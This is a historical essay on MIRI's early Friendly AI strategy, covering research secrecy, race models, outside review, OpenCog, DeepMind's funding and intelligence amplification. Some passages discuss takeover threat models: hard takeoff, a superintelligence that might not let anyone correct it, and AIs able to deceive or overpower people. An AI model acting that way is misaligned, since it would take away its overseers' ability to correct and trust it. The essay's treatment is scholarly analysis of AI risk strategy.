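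In the toy model of the race, the careful project that needs twenty years faces careless rivals with a 2% yearly chance of success. A discovery then saves the careful project two years. If the discovery is about building AGI, publishing it raises the careless projects' yearly chance to 3%. If it is about safety, publishing it leads a quarter of the careless projects to become careful, which lowers the yearly chance to 1.5%.

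| Discovery | Careful project's duration | Careless projects' yearly chance | Chance that no careless project finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years | 2% | 67% |
| How to build AGI, kept secret | 18 years | 2% | 70% |
| How to build AGI, published | 18 years | 3% | 58% |
| How to make AGI safe, published | 18 years | 1.5% | 76% |

One reader of the Eurisko proposal dismissed withholding information as "security by obscurity", the programmers' term for protecting a system by hiding how it works. The reader thought secrecy would make it easier for a rogue to outsmart mainstream researchers, and preferred to keep the good side as well informed as the bad so that it could counter a hostile AGI with one of its own. But if Friendliness takes extra work, careless builders with the same information will finish earlier, and Yudkowsky's reasoning about the first AI implies that the good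 side might then have no time to respond.

Luke Muehlhauser defended a limited form of secrecy when he became executive director. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he looked forward to a rigorous textbook on Friendly AI but did not want it to explain how to build dangerous systems, which he compared to leaving out instructions for making an airborne virus that could kill hundreds of millions of people. In January 2012 he extended the idea to forecasts. He wrote that if the Institute had a convincing private case that AGI was only ten years away, it might take the case to individual supporters instead of publicising it, because a public forecast could lead to hundreds of well-funded AGI programs.

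### The same theory can serve both purposes

Yudkowsky insisted that research on Friendliness and research on AGI were not separate subjects, which complicated the policy. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he told Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, that "FAI problems are AGI problems" with the unstable solutions ruled out.

His reasoning in the Eurisko discussion was that a Friendly AI has to modify itself precisely, which requires a precise theory of the intelligence doing the modifying. He expected this theory to resemble probability theory and decision theory but to be more powerful. He thought a program like Eurisko would instead throw together whatever worked until it was intelligent enough for a hard takeoff. At the Singularity Summit in 2011, he said that most of what one needed to know to build Friendly AI was a rigorous understanding of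 AGI. If so, a rule against publishing anything useful for AGI would cover most of the research his plan required.

A theory of stable self-improvement is also a theory of self-improvement, but it is less useful to builders who are content with whatever works, because they have little need for a proof that the AI's goals will survive. Another participant in the Eurisko discussion, who had lost interest in improvised AI after studying more rigorous methods, saw very little overlap between the two approaches. If that was right, the Institute could have published much of its theory without greatly helping careless builders.

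The asymmetry also sets no clear limit on what to keep secret. One reader pointed out that the fear of someone using a safe AI's ideas to build an unsafe one is an argument against working on AI at all, or even talking about it. Muehlhauser wrote in early 2013 that decisions about what to publish had to be made case by case, and that he would meet Yudkowsky and a few others the following week to decide about one piece of research. That year MIRI published *Tiling Agents*, which is about how an AI can approve its own successors. A critic on LessWrong complained that MIRI was working on problems that would bring AGI closer, such as decision theory. There is little sign that this work did so, since the leading systems of 2026 came from a different line of research.

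### What the secrecy cost

Outsiders had trouble telling whether there was any hidden progress. In December 2008 a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay *What I Think, If Not Why* complained of having seen no progress since 2004. Another asked whether only running code would count, and cited Overcoming Bias's more than 250,000 monthly page views as evidence of progress. Other readers had asked Yudkowsky that autumn for a formal definition of "Friendly", or for any quantitative argument.

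Even Tallinn, an important donor, said that his knowledge of the Institute's research was limited. He told Karnofsky this in May 2011, when they discussed what the Institute had produced, five months after he had offered to match donations to it. He also said that by far its most important contribution was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI in the first place (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). GiveWell complained about the missing evidence a year later.

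Academics were harder to win over. In November 2011, a LessWrong user claimed in *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor*, a question put to Muehlhauser, that essentially no academics believed the Institute was doing high-quality research. Carl Shulman, who worked at the Institute, replied that the philosopher David Chalmers considered its decision theory a major advance, but that Chalmers was frustrated that the Institute had not done more to communicate it to specialists. Shulman agreed that the Institute was poorly integrated with academia, and named recruiting and "the policies of secrecy" as the big issues.

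Secrecy made recruiting even harder. One commenter on *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* noted that the Institute needed people to take it seriously in order to attract money and researchers, but might think the evidence that would persuade them was too dangerous to release. Another predicted that it would consider most of its progress too dangerous to release, since Yudkowsky had already treated some decision theory thought experiments as risky. Muehlhauser doubted this and said that researchers could do a lot of the work in the open. A third commenter suggested that the Institute could earn trust in its secret work by doing rigorous public work on safer subjects. This was a sensible compromise, but it required papers that the Institute had mostly not written.

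Open discussion helped the Institute's work on decision theory. Yudkowsky at first resisted requests to explain his theory on LessWrong because it would take a long series of posts. Once readers began discussing the subject, they made progress on it, and some became research associates at the Institute. Wei Dai urged Muehlhauser to open the Institute's strategy to public discussion too. Muehlhauser expected to learn more from an hour each with Paul Christiano and Nick Bostrom than from four hours of writing for casual readers, and he worried that he would sound crazy to readers without the background.

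Outside help can outweigh the danger of helping rivals. In the hypothetical race above, suppose that publishing the discovery about AGI raises the careless projects' yearly chance of finishing to 3% but also attracts enough researchers to finish the careful project in ten years. The careful project has a 74% chance of finishing first, compared with 70% if it keeps the secret and works alone for eighteen years.

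### Can a closed team trust its own checks?

The most serious drawback of secrecy was that fewer people could find mistakes. In 2008, a reader asked Yudkowsky which experts would check his work and how he would know they were not yes-men. In 2011, Shulman proposed addressing this problem by choosing a team with very high standards of proof, able to abandon any design it could not show to be safe.

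Wei Dai was afraid that such a team would prove a design safe and be wrong, either in the proof or in its definition of safety. He said that this still happened often in cryptography after decades of research. Someone asked why he compared Friendliness with cryptography and not with proofs that an algorithm is correct, which seem to fail less often. He answered that people can test algorithms and throw out the bad ones before trying to prove them correct, and that "correct" is easier to define than "secure". He thought Friendliness was even harder to test and to define than security.

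He returned to the subject in 2025, in the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. A commenter who had entered the field after MIRI settled much of its strategy defended the old plan in principle. The commenter said they would probably want a team to go ahead if it really had a solution, had checked everything three or four times, and had found a sane and moral way to decide how to use it.

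Wei Dai answered that nobody could trust those checks if a small team was aiming for speed and secrecy. Some widely used cryptographic systems had published proofs of security, which the whole research community could examine and had good reasons to attack. Years later they turned out to be insecure because the proofs relied on a false assumption, for example about what an attacker could do. Cryptography is also a simpler and much better understood problem than Friendly AI. Dai also did not see how a team working in haste and in secret could use any moral process to decide what to do with the world.

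The commenter thought this proved too much, since it would also imply that nobody could know a cryptographic system was secure. With a lot of care, experts can build systems that are probably quite secure, although the guarantee depends on unproved mathematical conjectures and covers only certain kinds of attack. The fact that many people are wrongly confident in systems they designed does not prove that an expert can never know a system is secure. If an amazing set of insights survived comprehensive scrutiny, using it might be a good plan.

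Wei Dai said he would be more comfortable if "comprehensive scrutiny" meant thousands of world-class researchers working for years or decades, in institutions designed to counter human bias. His model was academic cryptography and the public process that the American standards agency NIST uses to choose algorithms. Even then he would worry about dangers nobody had thought of. He wrote that MIRI had not planned anything like this and could not have, because it needed speed and secrecy. The two eventually agreed that Yudkowsky had been somewhat overconfident and that nobody knew how to meet the very high standard to which an AGI project should be held. They still disagreed about how overconfident he had been, and about how far a team could lower the standard in desperate circumstances.

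Wei Dai had the better argument about this plan, although the commenter was right that experts can know a system is secure in a defined sense. For a superintelligence, the team would also have to know that its definition of security covered everything important. Users can usually replace a cryptographic system after researchers break it, but a badly designed superintelligence might not let anyone correct it.

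A second group of reviewers can greatly increase the chance of finding every flaw. If a design has ten subtle flaws and the team has a 90% chance of finding each one, the team has only a 35% chance of finding all ten (0.9^10). If outsiders independently have a 90% chance of finding each flaw that the team misses, the chance of finding all ten rises to 90% (0.99^10).

However, Wei Dai's remedy of publishing a nearly complete design for decades of review would have defeated the purpose of the secrecy, because careless builders would have had those decades to finish it. Confidential outside review might have been a compromise, but it would have involved far fewer reviewers than the thousands he wanted. The Institute's plan needed both secrecy and a degree of certainty that secrecy made almost impossible to reach.

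### How much the Institute withheld

Much of the Institute's work went unpublished because it had too few people who could turn its ideas into papers, not because the work was secret. In his December 2011 answers, Muehlhauser estimated that 30 to 40 papers were waiting for someone to write them. He also saw little point in spending dozens of hours revising an article for a journal and then waiting between four months and two years for it to appear.

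Shulman's remark shows that Yudkowsky held some work back, but not how much. No important idea about building AGI is publicly known to have come from that work. MIRI's confidential research from 2018 on was a later program. Wei Dai wrote in 2025 that Yudkowsky's ideas for building a Friendly AI were "wide of the mark". He thought this was lucky, because a design that almost worked might have destroyed the world.

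If the withheld ideas belonged to the same approach, publishing them would probably not have helped careless builders much. But no public list of them exists, so nobody outside the institute can check. They are absent from later AI research, which could mean either that they were worthless or that they were valuable and Yudkowsky succeeded in keeping them secret.

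## Dealings with outside AGI researchers, from OpenCog to DeepMind

Yudkowsky kept some of his ideas from other AGI researchers, but the Institute tried to influence what they built in case one of them finished first. It began by writing guidelines for them and later funded an outside AGI project.

### The 2001 guidelines

The Institute (SIAI) published the "SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI" on 14 June 2001, a day before the finished version of *Creating Friendly AI*, according to Timelines. The Guidelines turned the theory in *Creating Friendly AI* into recommendations. Some were for features that Yudkowsky thought AI projects might need soon, so that programmers would not have to redesign their systems later to make them Friendly.

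How much a project had to do depended on how capable its AI was. In the theory as summarised on the Alignment Forum's wiki under *Creating Friendly AI*, an AI with any real general intelligence must treat its stated goal as evidence of something outside itself, and needs a well-understood record of the reasons behind its programmers' moral opinions. Once a hard takeoff is even remotely possible, it must also be able to discover more about Friendliness without help and improve its own architecture.

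McCullagh reported in April 2001 that Yudkowsky wanted the Guidelines to play the role in AI that the Foresight Institute's guidelines played in nanotechnology. Foresight had proposed that only companies accepting its rules should receive nanotechnology hardware. Anyone could try to write an AI on an ordinary computer, so the Singularity Institute had nothing similar to withhold and had to rely on persuasion.

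Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and an editor of a leading AI journal, told McCullagh he was not at all concerned about whether AI would be friendly, because he thought making a reasonably intelligent system friendly would be relatively easy compared with building one. Another well-known researcher called Yudkowsky's essay worthless speculation and asked to hear from him when he had running code. Yudkowsky (2001), in *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, replied that the Institute told everyone it had no code and was begging for money to write some. He asked how anyone would know the Institute was worth funding if it did nothing in the meantime.

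Two years later, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, raised a more detailed objection. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he pointed out that several recommendations depended on words that the Institute had not defined rigorously, such as "valid", "good", "mistaken" and "programmers' intentions". He expected corporations and governments to own the most powerful AIs and to define these words to suit themselves. A company could then follow the Guidelines exactly and still build an AI that served its profits. Hibbard wanted a public agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules, and when the Institute asked him for a draft regulation, he wrote one.

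Yudkowsky agreed that the theory was incomplete, but he thought Hibbard was worried about the wrong thing. Anyone able to give an AI a chosen set of values could also give it a fair one, he wrote, and anyone who wanted to use an AI for something as petty as profit would not understand the subject well enough to control it. He thought the danger was that such people would destroy the world by mistake. He had never meant the Guidelines to constrain unwilling programmers, and he did not believe any rules could. He added that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researcher already understood enough "to have written the same guidelines from scratch".

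This was a large retreat from 2001, when Yudkowsky had told McCullagh that any fairly advanced AI project could readily implement what the Institute had. By 2003 he thought written advice would protect only people who hardly needed it. Hibbard's forecast about who would own the most powerful AIs has turned out to be right. Yudkowsky's reply assumed that nobody could learn to steer an AI well enough to profit from it without also understanding how to make it safe.

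### How OpenCog was meant to work

Ben Goertzel was one of the few AGI researchers who liked the Institute's work from the start. He has a doctorate in mathematics, and in 2001 he was chief technology officer of Webmind, which was trying to build a thinking machine. In an endorsement at the start of *Creating Friendly AI*, he called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. Webmind had more than 120 employees at its peak but ran out of money when the dot-com bubble burst. While the company was closing, Yudkowsky asked on a mailing list whether anyone had tried explaining to Webmind's program that it was about to die.

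Goertzel continued the work at a new company, Novamente. In 2008 the Institute and Novamente launched OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. The Institute gave a grant, and Novamente donated software and designs it developed between 2001 and 2007.

OpenCog combined several AI methods around one shared store of knowledge, a network called the Atomspace. Its nodes stand for things, ideas or procedures, and its links stand for the relations between them. Each item carries an estimate of how likely it is to be true, a measure of how much evidence supports the estimate, and a number for how important it is at the moment. Different programs then work on the network:

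- **Probabilistic reasoning** draws uncertain conclusions from uncertain beliefs.
- **Program evolution** generates many small programs, tests them on a task and makes variations of those that do best.
- **Attention allocation** works like a small economy, in which useful items earn a larger share of the computer's time and memory.

Goertzel was particularly interested in virtual pets, so a simulated dog makes a good illustration. Suppose that the dog sees an unfamiliar round object. In its experience, 80% of round objects are toys, and its owner wants it to fetch half of all toys but only 5% of other things. If roundness has no further bearing on the question, the dog can estimate the chance that its owner wants this object as

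0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 41%.

If that seems worth a try, program evolution can look for a sequence of movements that brings the object back, and reasoning can discard sequences that are unlikely to work. Goertzel called this mutual help cognitive synergy. Each method alone gets stuck on some problems, and he hoped the others would help it continue before it had wasted much time.

Yudkowsky also believed intelligence needed many cooperating parts, but OpenCog lacked what he had insisted on since 2002, a theory of how to keep an AGI's goals stable. Goertzel planned to learn about an AGI's ethics by raising an AGI. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that he promised virtual pets, robot children and artificial bioscientists in his talk at that year's Singularity Summit. In 2006 he had given a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", and he now said seven years were left, if people really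 tried.

### A director of research who directed one project

The Institute made Goertzel its director of research in 2007. A Lifeboat Foundation biography from those years, *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, describes him as responsible for overseeing the direction of the Institute's research division. Goertzel later wrote that OpenCog was the only research he had ever directed there. Other people ran everything else, which suited him, and occasional talk of working together more closely came to nothing. In the summer of 2008, Google Summer of Code, which pays students to contribute to open-source software, funded eleven interns to work on OpenCog.

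Tyler Emerson, the executive director who had made the arrangement, left early in 2009, and Michael Vassar took over. In an October 2010 essay on his blog, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies also published, Goertzel wrote that the relationship "diminished substantially" after this change and that the Institute then decided OpenCog was outside its focus. After some delay he gave up his title, since he was no longer directing any of the Institute's research, but he stayed on as an adviser. He described all this as ordinary for a small start-up and wrote that the Institute had been instrumental in getting OpenCog started.

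The Institute was less forthcoming. In the LessWrong discussion *Advice for AI makers*, in January 2010, a reader wondered why it had hired Goertzel, complained that nobody there would answer the question, and suspected that the appointment was a compromise after an internal power struggle. Yudkowsky answered briefly that he and Goertzel were each convinced that the other was "mostly harmless". When someone asked whether he thought this of Goertzel because Goertzel was sensible about the danger or because he seemed unlikely to succeed, Yudkowsky replied that the reason was "wholly perceived impotence".

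That explains why he tolerated the project but not why the Institute paid for it. A passage that another reader quoted in the same discussion suggests a motive. In it, Yudkowsky complained that nothing the Institute did to become more credible made any difference. He said it had supported OpenCog because critics said it wrote no code, and had made Professor Goertzel director of research because they said Yudkowsky had no academic credentials. If the Institute funded OpenCog mainly to gain credibility, it had little reason to continue once that failed.

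The two accounts are compatible. Goertzel describes an organisation that changed its priorities under a new leader, and Yudkowsky's remarks show that he had never expected much from the project. Goertzel also gave a deeper reason for the Institute's lack of practical AGI work, which was that its researchers believed such work would probably kill everyone. The grant is harder to reconcile with the secrecy of the same period. In 2008 the Institute helped to put a new AGI project's code online for anyone to use, but in 2009 Yudkowsky was glad that Eurisko's code had stayed private.

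Readers also noticed that the title might help Goertzel raise money elsewhere. He had been working with the AI researcher Hugo de Garis on a project at Xiamen University, funded by a Chinese government grant. One reader asked how the Institute could talk anyone out of building an AGI when its own research director was helping China build one. Yudkowsky answered that de Garis was about a hundred times more harmless than Goertzel. Yudkowsky was right that OpenCog would not produce a dangerous AGI, but supporting AGI projects that one expects to fail does little to make the successful ones safer.

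Goertzel (2021) still listed himself as chairman of the OpenCog Foundation eleven years after leaving his post at the Institute.

### Goertzel's case against the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel wrote the 2010 essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* after supporters of the Institute filled the comments on one of his blog posts. Several told him that building an AGI without a proof of Friendliness was essentially the same as killing everyone, and one compared it to the Holocaust.

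He defined the Scary Idea as the claim that progress towards advanced AGI, without a design that is provably not dangerous, is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity, but objected to "highly likely". He wrote that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had published on the subject without finding a clear argument for it, so he put one together himself from four premises.

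Goertzel found it reasonably plausible that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans. But he thought it possible that great intelligence tends to bring a sense of connection with the universe, and with it a reluctance to crush other beings.

**Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with values roughly like ours could soon drift into having little respect for them.** Goertzel thought that human values were fairly robust, because they had changed throughout history and already took many forms. This is weak evidence about an AGI, because all those changes took place in human brains with the same basic emotions and needs. A mind without those emotions and needs might not change within the same limits.

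**A hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AGI reaches a certain level, and people will have little hope of stopping it.** Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but could not estimate the odds. He considered it very unlikely before an AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very bright human, and he expected the approach to that level to be somewhat gradual. Much of his argument depends on this expectation, because a gradual approach would give people a warning.

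He had no strong opinion on whether a hard takeoff that starts from an AGI without a provably Friendly design will probably produce an AGI that does not respect humans' right to exist. He thought the answer would depend on many features of the AGI, which researchers could identify by experimenting with early versions.

Goertzel accepted that the conclusion followed from the premises. He also noted that Robin Hanson, Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil knew the Institute's views well and did not accept the Scary Idea. Hanson's doubts about a sudden takeoff are well documented. Bostrom is a weaker example, since he had warned that artificial minds need not resemble human ones, and he may have differed from the Institute mainly in how confident he was.

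Goertzel's doubts about provable safety came partly from GOLEM, his own theoretical design. He thought GOLEM came closer to provable safety than anything the Institute had made public, but it needed far too much computing power to build. He dismissed CEV as a great science-fiction idea and thought people would do better to teach an AGI human values by living and working with it, although this could not guarantee safety.

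### Learning by building

Goertzel proposed four steps instead:

1. Build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, characters in video games and robot servants.
2. Study how they behave, looking at their ethics as well as their intelligence.
3. Develop a theory of both from the results.
4. Let humanity decide what to do next. It might build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and stop dangerous technology.

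He feared malicious people misusing the early AGIs more than he feared the AGIs taking off by themselves. He also thought that delay would lead to deaths, because advanced AGI could cure diseases and protect people from other technologies. He summed up this argument by accusing anyone who held AGI back of killing his grandmother.

The grandmother argument can be tested with rough numbers. About 55 million of the world's nearly 7 billion people died in 2010, or 0.8%. Even if AGI would have prevented all those deaths, and even without counting future generations, delaying it by a year would save more lives than it lost if the delay lowered the risk of human extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. Goertzel could therefore be right that doom was not "highly likely" and still be wrong about how to proceed. If there was a 40% chance of a hard takeoff, and a 50% chance that it would end in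 extinction, the total risk would be 20%. A year of work that removed a twentieth of that risk, or one percentage point, would justify the delay. Goertzel's stronger point was that a year of theory without experiments might barely reduce the risk.

The Institute's supporters feared that an early AGI might rapidly become much more intelligent while researchers were still experimenting on it. Even if none did, good behavior in a toddler-level AGI would not show how it would behave once it was more intelligent than its teachers. Goertzel's method of experimenting with early AGIs works if they show the problems of advanced ones in a milder form, but Yudkowsky expected some of the most important problems to appear only when an AI could deceive or overpower people.

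AI companies have since followed a path much closer to Goertzel's than to the Institute's. They build systems, study how those systems misbehave, and use the results when they train the next ones. This has taught researchers a lot about real AI that nobody had worked out from theory. But humanity has not made the collective choice that was Goertzel's last step. Instead, companies decide when to move on, mostly in competition with each other.

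### The 2012 dialogue

Muehlhauser took up the disagreement for the Institute in January 2012. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) began with the two men's shared views. Both thought that involuntary death was bad and preventable with the right technology, that humans could enhance themselves by merging with machines, and that humanity was on a risky course. Goertzel also thought it almost obvious that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one could do enormous good. This puzzled one reader, who asked whether Goertzel was sure that his own project would produce a controlled explosion or simply did not see why the chance of an uncontrolled one would alarm anyone.

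Muehlhauser and Goertzel differed over whether a very intelligent AI could keep a pointless goal. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, Goertzel considered a superintelligence whose makers wanted it only to calculate the digits of pi. He thought such a mind might be very unlikely to have so simple a goal. He expected that once the AI was connected to the real world, it would probably end up pursuing "some different, less idiotic goal". A reader replied that some humans happily spend their lives studying pi, although nothing in their nature tells them to.

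The Institute's main answer, which it illustrated with Gandhi and the pill, was that an AI that wants to calculate pi has no reason to want to stop. It can call the goal idiotic only if it already has some other standard to judge by. Goertzel could reply that real minds do not protect their goals perfectly, and that an AI's experience might change its goal whether or not it wanted the change. But if goals drift like that, an artificial toddler that has learned to be kind may stop being kind as it grows up. Goertzel's argument about pi is therefore hard to reconcile with his confidence in a good upbringing. This kind of drift was also the reason the Institute wanted proofs about self-modification.

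Goertzel later continued the argument with other opponents. In *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) argued against Bostrom's book of the same name, which he read as calling for heavy regulation of advanced AI and perhaps for limiting it to a few government-approved researchers.

### Shane Legg, DeepMind and Peter Thiel

Shane Legg, a New Zealander who had worked for Goertzel at Webmind, turned out to be the most important of the outside researchers. Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* cites an article that traces Legg's introduction to the idea of AGI to a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Legg has also credited Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, so the talk was probably not the only influence. The talk would not have been much of a warning about AGI, because Yudkowsky still wanted to reach superintelligence as fast as possible then.

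Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, and Mustafa Suleyman. They needed an investor to fund AGI research when few people took it seriously. According to the article that Wei Dai cites, Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel, the Institute's best-known donor. Hassabis has said in interviews that he met Thiel at a party connected with the 2010 Singularity Summit in San Francisco, and got his attention by talking about chess instead of pitching the company. Thiel's venture fund became one of DeepMind's first investors, and Google bought the company in 2014.

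Wei Dai could not find Yudkowsky's reasons for making the introduction. Yudkowsky may have hoped that people who knew about the danger would be more careful than other builders, which had been the purpose of the Guidelines. Legg did take the danger seriously. In 2011 he told an interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered disease. The Institute had more success with him on this point than with Goertzel. But Legg drew a different conclusion from the danger than Yudkowsky had in 2002, and went ahead with building AGI before anyone had a theory of Friendliness.

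DeepMind's introduction to Thiel probably did more for AGI research than any theory the Institute was keeping secret. DeepMind could immediately spend Thiel's money on researchers and computers, whereas a rival would have had to understand an unpublished idea and turn it into a program.

### Did the Institute speed up its competitors?

Wei Dai writes that the Institute's plan to build a Friendly AI "predictably inspired others (such as DeepMind and OpenAI) to join the race". He says the plan also made it very hard for people who wanted to pause AI development to attract attention and money.

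Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Wei Dai in the comments. Byrnes had not been around at the time and described his reply as about a quarter devil's advocacy. He argued that Wei Dai had treated two of Yudkowsky's decisions as one: to try to build a Friendly AI, and to tell the world how important superintelligent AI would be. The Institute could have worked on its AI without giving talks or introducing anyone to investors, and Yudkowsky could have done those things without planning to build an AI. Byrnes therefore counted the talk that Legg heard and the introduction to Thiel as publicity and networking. He said he would be surprised if Hassabis had founded DeepMind partly to beat the Institute. He guessed that Hassabis expected it to fail and regarded it as a safety group with no bearing on how to build AI, since DeepMind took a very different technical approach.

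Byrnes agreed that the publicity had probably brought powerful AI closer, which he thought was bad. But he said it had also helped create the field of AI safety, and he was inclined to think that people should hear about a danger to their lives. He pointed out that Wei Dai himself had urged the Institute in 2004 to put more effort into highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave some support to both of them in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing a severe critic of his company, so he may have exaggerated. His examples show real influence, but they mostly fit Byrnes's explanation, because none of them depends on anyone feeling threatened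 by the Institute's own project.

No one knows how much time the competitors gained. DeepMind might have found another investor a year or two later. Most of the progress since then has come from training large neural networks, a technique that academic researchers developed independently of the Institute.

Byrnes's distinction fits OpenAI less well than DeepMind. In May 2015, while planning what became OpenAI, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Yudkowsky had argued similarly in 2001, when he rejected a ban and wanted a careful project to win the race. Altman may have reached this view on his own. But the Institute had spent years telling people that AI was dangerous and that the right response was to build a safe one first, and its audience could easily accept that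 response along with the warning.

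## Rival strategies: enhancing human intelligence, delay and public warning

Some people accepted the Institute's warning about Unfriendly AI but thought that racing to build a Friendly one was the wrong response. Wei Dai was the most persistent of them. In a 2004 message, quoted in his *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he suggested that the Institute might do more good by putting more resources into "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI". He also wanted the Institute to study human cognition and plan for intelligence amplification (making humans more intelligent, by genetic selection or other means) so that people could handle AI better.

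The idea was older than the Institute. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had described it in a 1993 essay as one of several routes to the Singularity. Wei Dai read the essay in college and expected whole academic disciplines to study which route humanity should take.

### A generation of geniuses

In *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011), Wei Dai made the full case for enhancing human intelligence first. He assumed that humanity would eventually need a Friendly superintelligence, because he did not expect a world with nothing more intelligent than present-day humans to stay stable for billions of years. But he doubted that present-day humans should build it. He argued that people below some level of intelligence have almost no chance of building a Friendly AI. Humans seemed to him "at best just barely smart enough" to build an Unfriendly one, and he thought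 it would be a strange coincidence if both tasks required the same level of intelligence. If building a Friendly AI took at least ten people with an IQ of 200, there would be little point in trying before such people existed.

He also considered the risk of building a bad AI by accident. People who cannot build any AI do not face this risk, and people of very great ability might avoid the mistake. The risk is highest somewhere in between, where he feared humanity already was.

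Wei Dai therefore proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people as able as John von Neumann, one of the great mathematicians of the twentieth century. Until they grew up and could work on Friendly AI, everyone else would try to delay all significant AI projects. Carl Shulman had written in 2009 about a faster method called iterated embryo selection. A laboratory would grow eggs and sperm from the cells of the best embryos, combine them and select again, so that several generations could pass before any child was born. Wei Dai also mentioned drugs, brain surgery, and copying human brains into software and improving the copies. He thought that if one of these efforts ended in disaster, human values would be more likely to have some influence on what came afterwards.

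Others had reached the same conclusion. Justin Shovelain circulated a draft arguing for "IA first", meaning intelligence amplification before AI, and told Wei Dai that most of the two dozen people he showed it to agreed or nearly agreed. Wei Dai left the argument to Shovelain, who seemed to be making progress with it, and does not remember any online discussion of the draft after that. In 2025 Wei Dai suspected that Yudkowsky's enthusiasm for building Friendly AI directly had something to do with this, but he had no direct evidence. A commenter offered another explanation. When the commenter told people in recent years that someone should fund amplification, they asked if MIRI was already working on it, but it was not.

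### The Institute's answers

Yudkowsky had written in his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* that he would be "pleasantly surprised" if augmented humans built a Friendly AI before anyone else could, but that it would be difficult to convince him to slow down. His work on Friendly AI would do no harm if AI turned out to be much harder than enhancing human intelligence, but waiting could be fatal if AI was easier. He compared building AI to building a 747, and enhancing humans to inflating a bird to the same size, since it may be easier to design a large machine from scratch than to enlarge an animal that evolved to be small. He was not very confident about any of this, and said he might switch jobs if somebody found a technique for enhancing humans that was easier and safer than AI, and powerful enough to matter.

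Wei Dai replied that Yudkowsky had overlooked an important possibility, that amplification might be about as hard as Unfriendly AI and Friendly AI much harder than either. In that case, he argued, an attempt at Friendly AI would draw people and money away from amplification, help careless builders, and probably fail anyway. Yudkowsky had given this view some support in the same chapter, where he warned that building a Friendly AI might require redoing thirty years of research.

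Muehlhauser opened the Institute's strategy to public discussion in a series of posts called *AI Risk and Opportunity*, which began with Wei Dai's question about how to nudge the future in a good direction. In a 2013 post in the series, he answered Wei Dai and Shovelain. He doubted that Friendly AI required an IQ of 200. He thought that people with IQs between 130 and 170 could work it out in 50 to 150 years if they studied the right problems and were not in a race with the easier task of building an Unfriendly AI. He thought they lacked rationality and philosophical skill, and he was not convinced that either kept improving above an IQ of about 140.

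His main worry was that everyone would use intelligence amplification. It would speed up the economy and science, and he leaned towards thinking that slower economic growth gave the world a better chance of getting AI right, though he admitted that he still instinctively welcomed good economic news. Friendly AI researchers could hardly keep the technology to themselves unless it had a side effect, such as a 10% chance of cancer, that only committed altruists would accept.

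Muehlhauser's estimate counted against the Institute's plan more than against Wei Dai's. It left out the race against careless projects, but the Institute's plan depended on winning that race. If careless projects have a 2% chance of succeeding each year, a careful project that needs 50 years has a 36% chance of finishing first, and one that needs 150 years has a 5% chance.

Shulman thought that working on the problem would reveal whether it was too hard, because the strict team he had in mind would abandon any design it could not show to be safe. Habryka wrote in 2025 that this prediction had held up fairly well, since MIRI stopped when its later confidential research failed. But those researchers had no working AI to give up. A team with a nearly finished AI and a rival close behind would find it much harder to stop. It would also have spent years that other people could have used to develop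 intelligence amplification.

### Would more geniuses help?

Byrnes took the Institute's side in the 2025 discussion. He pointed out that most of today's geniuses do not work on Friendly AI, and thought they had done more to advance Unfriendly AI. The simplest assumption is that additional geniuses would speed up everything equally, so humanity would "wind up in the same place", only sooner.

In an invented example, a careful project needs 50 years at the present level of ability, and careless projects have a 2% chance of success each year. After 25 years, a generation of geniuses arrives and helps the careful project do its remaining 25 years of work in 15, so it finishes after 40 years instead of 50.

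| What happens | Length of the careful project | Chance that it finishes first |
|---|---|---|
| No geniuses and no delay | 50 years | 36% |
| The geniuses help only the careful project | 40 years | 45% |
| The geniuses speed up every project equally | 40 years | 36% |
| No geniuses, but rivals' yearly chance is halved for the first 25 years | 50 years | 47% |
| The geniuses speed up every project equally, after the same delay | 40 years | 47% |

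If Byrnes is right, only the delay does any good. Enhancing human intelligence helps only if the new geniuses are more inclined than present researchers to work on safety.

Wei Dai argued in 2011 that the danger of AI would be more obvious to people with enhanced intelligence, and that they would be less tempted to skip the safety work because it would seem less difficult. If even they could not build a Friendly AI without unacceptable risk, he expected them to realise it and find a more indirect way. Byrnes was unconvinced. As far as he could see, raw intelligence had little to do with whether someone understood the risks of AI and acted sensibly on them, and a few thousand geniuses would not replace the executives and politicians who make the decisions. He had more sympathy for selecting embryos for personality as well as intelligence, but nobody yet knows how to do that. He later added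 that parents would have no special reason to choose the personalities that would help.

One of Wei Dai's readers pointed out that getting the geniuses to reduce the risk from AI "is itself an alignment problem". Wei Dai had good reason to think that greater ability would help people solve Friendly AI, but little evidence that it would make them want to solve it.

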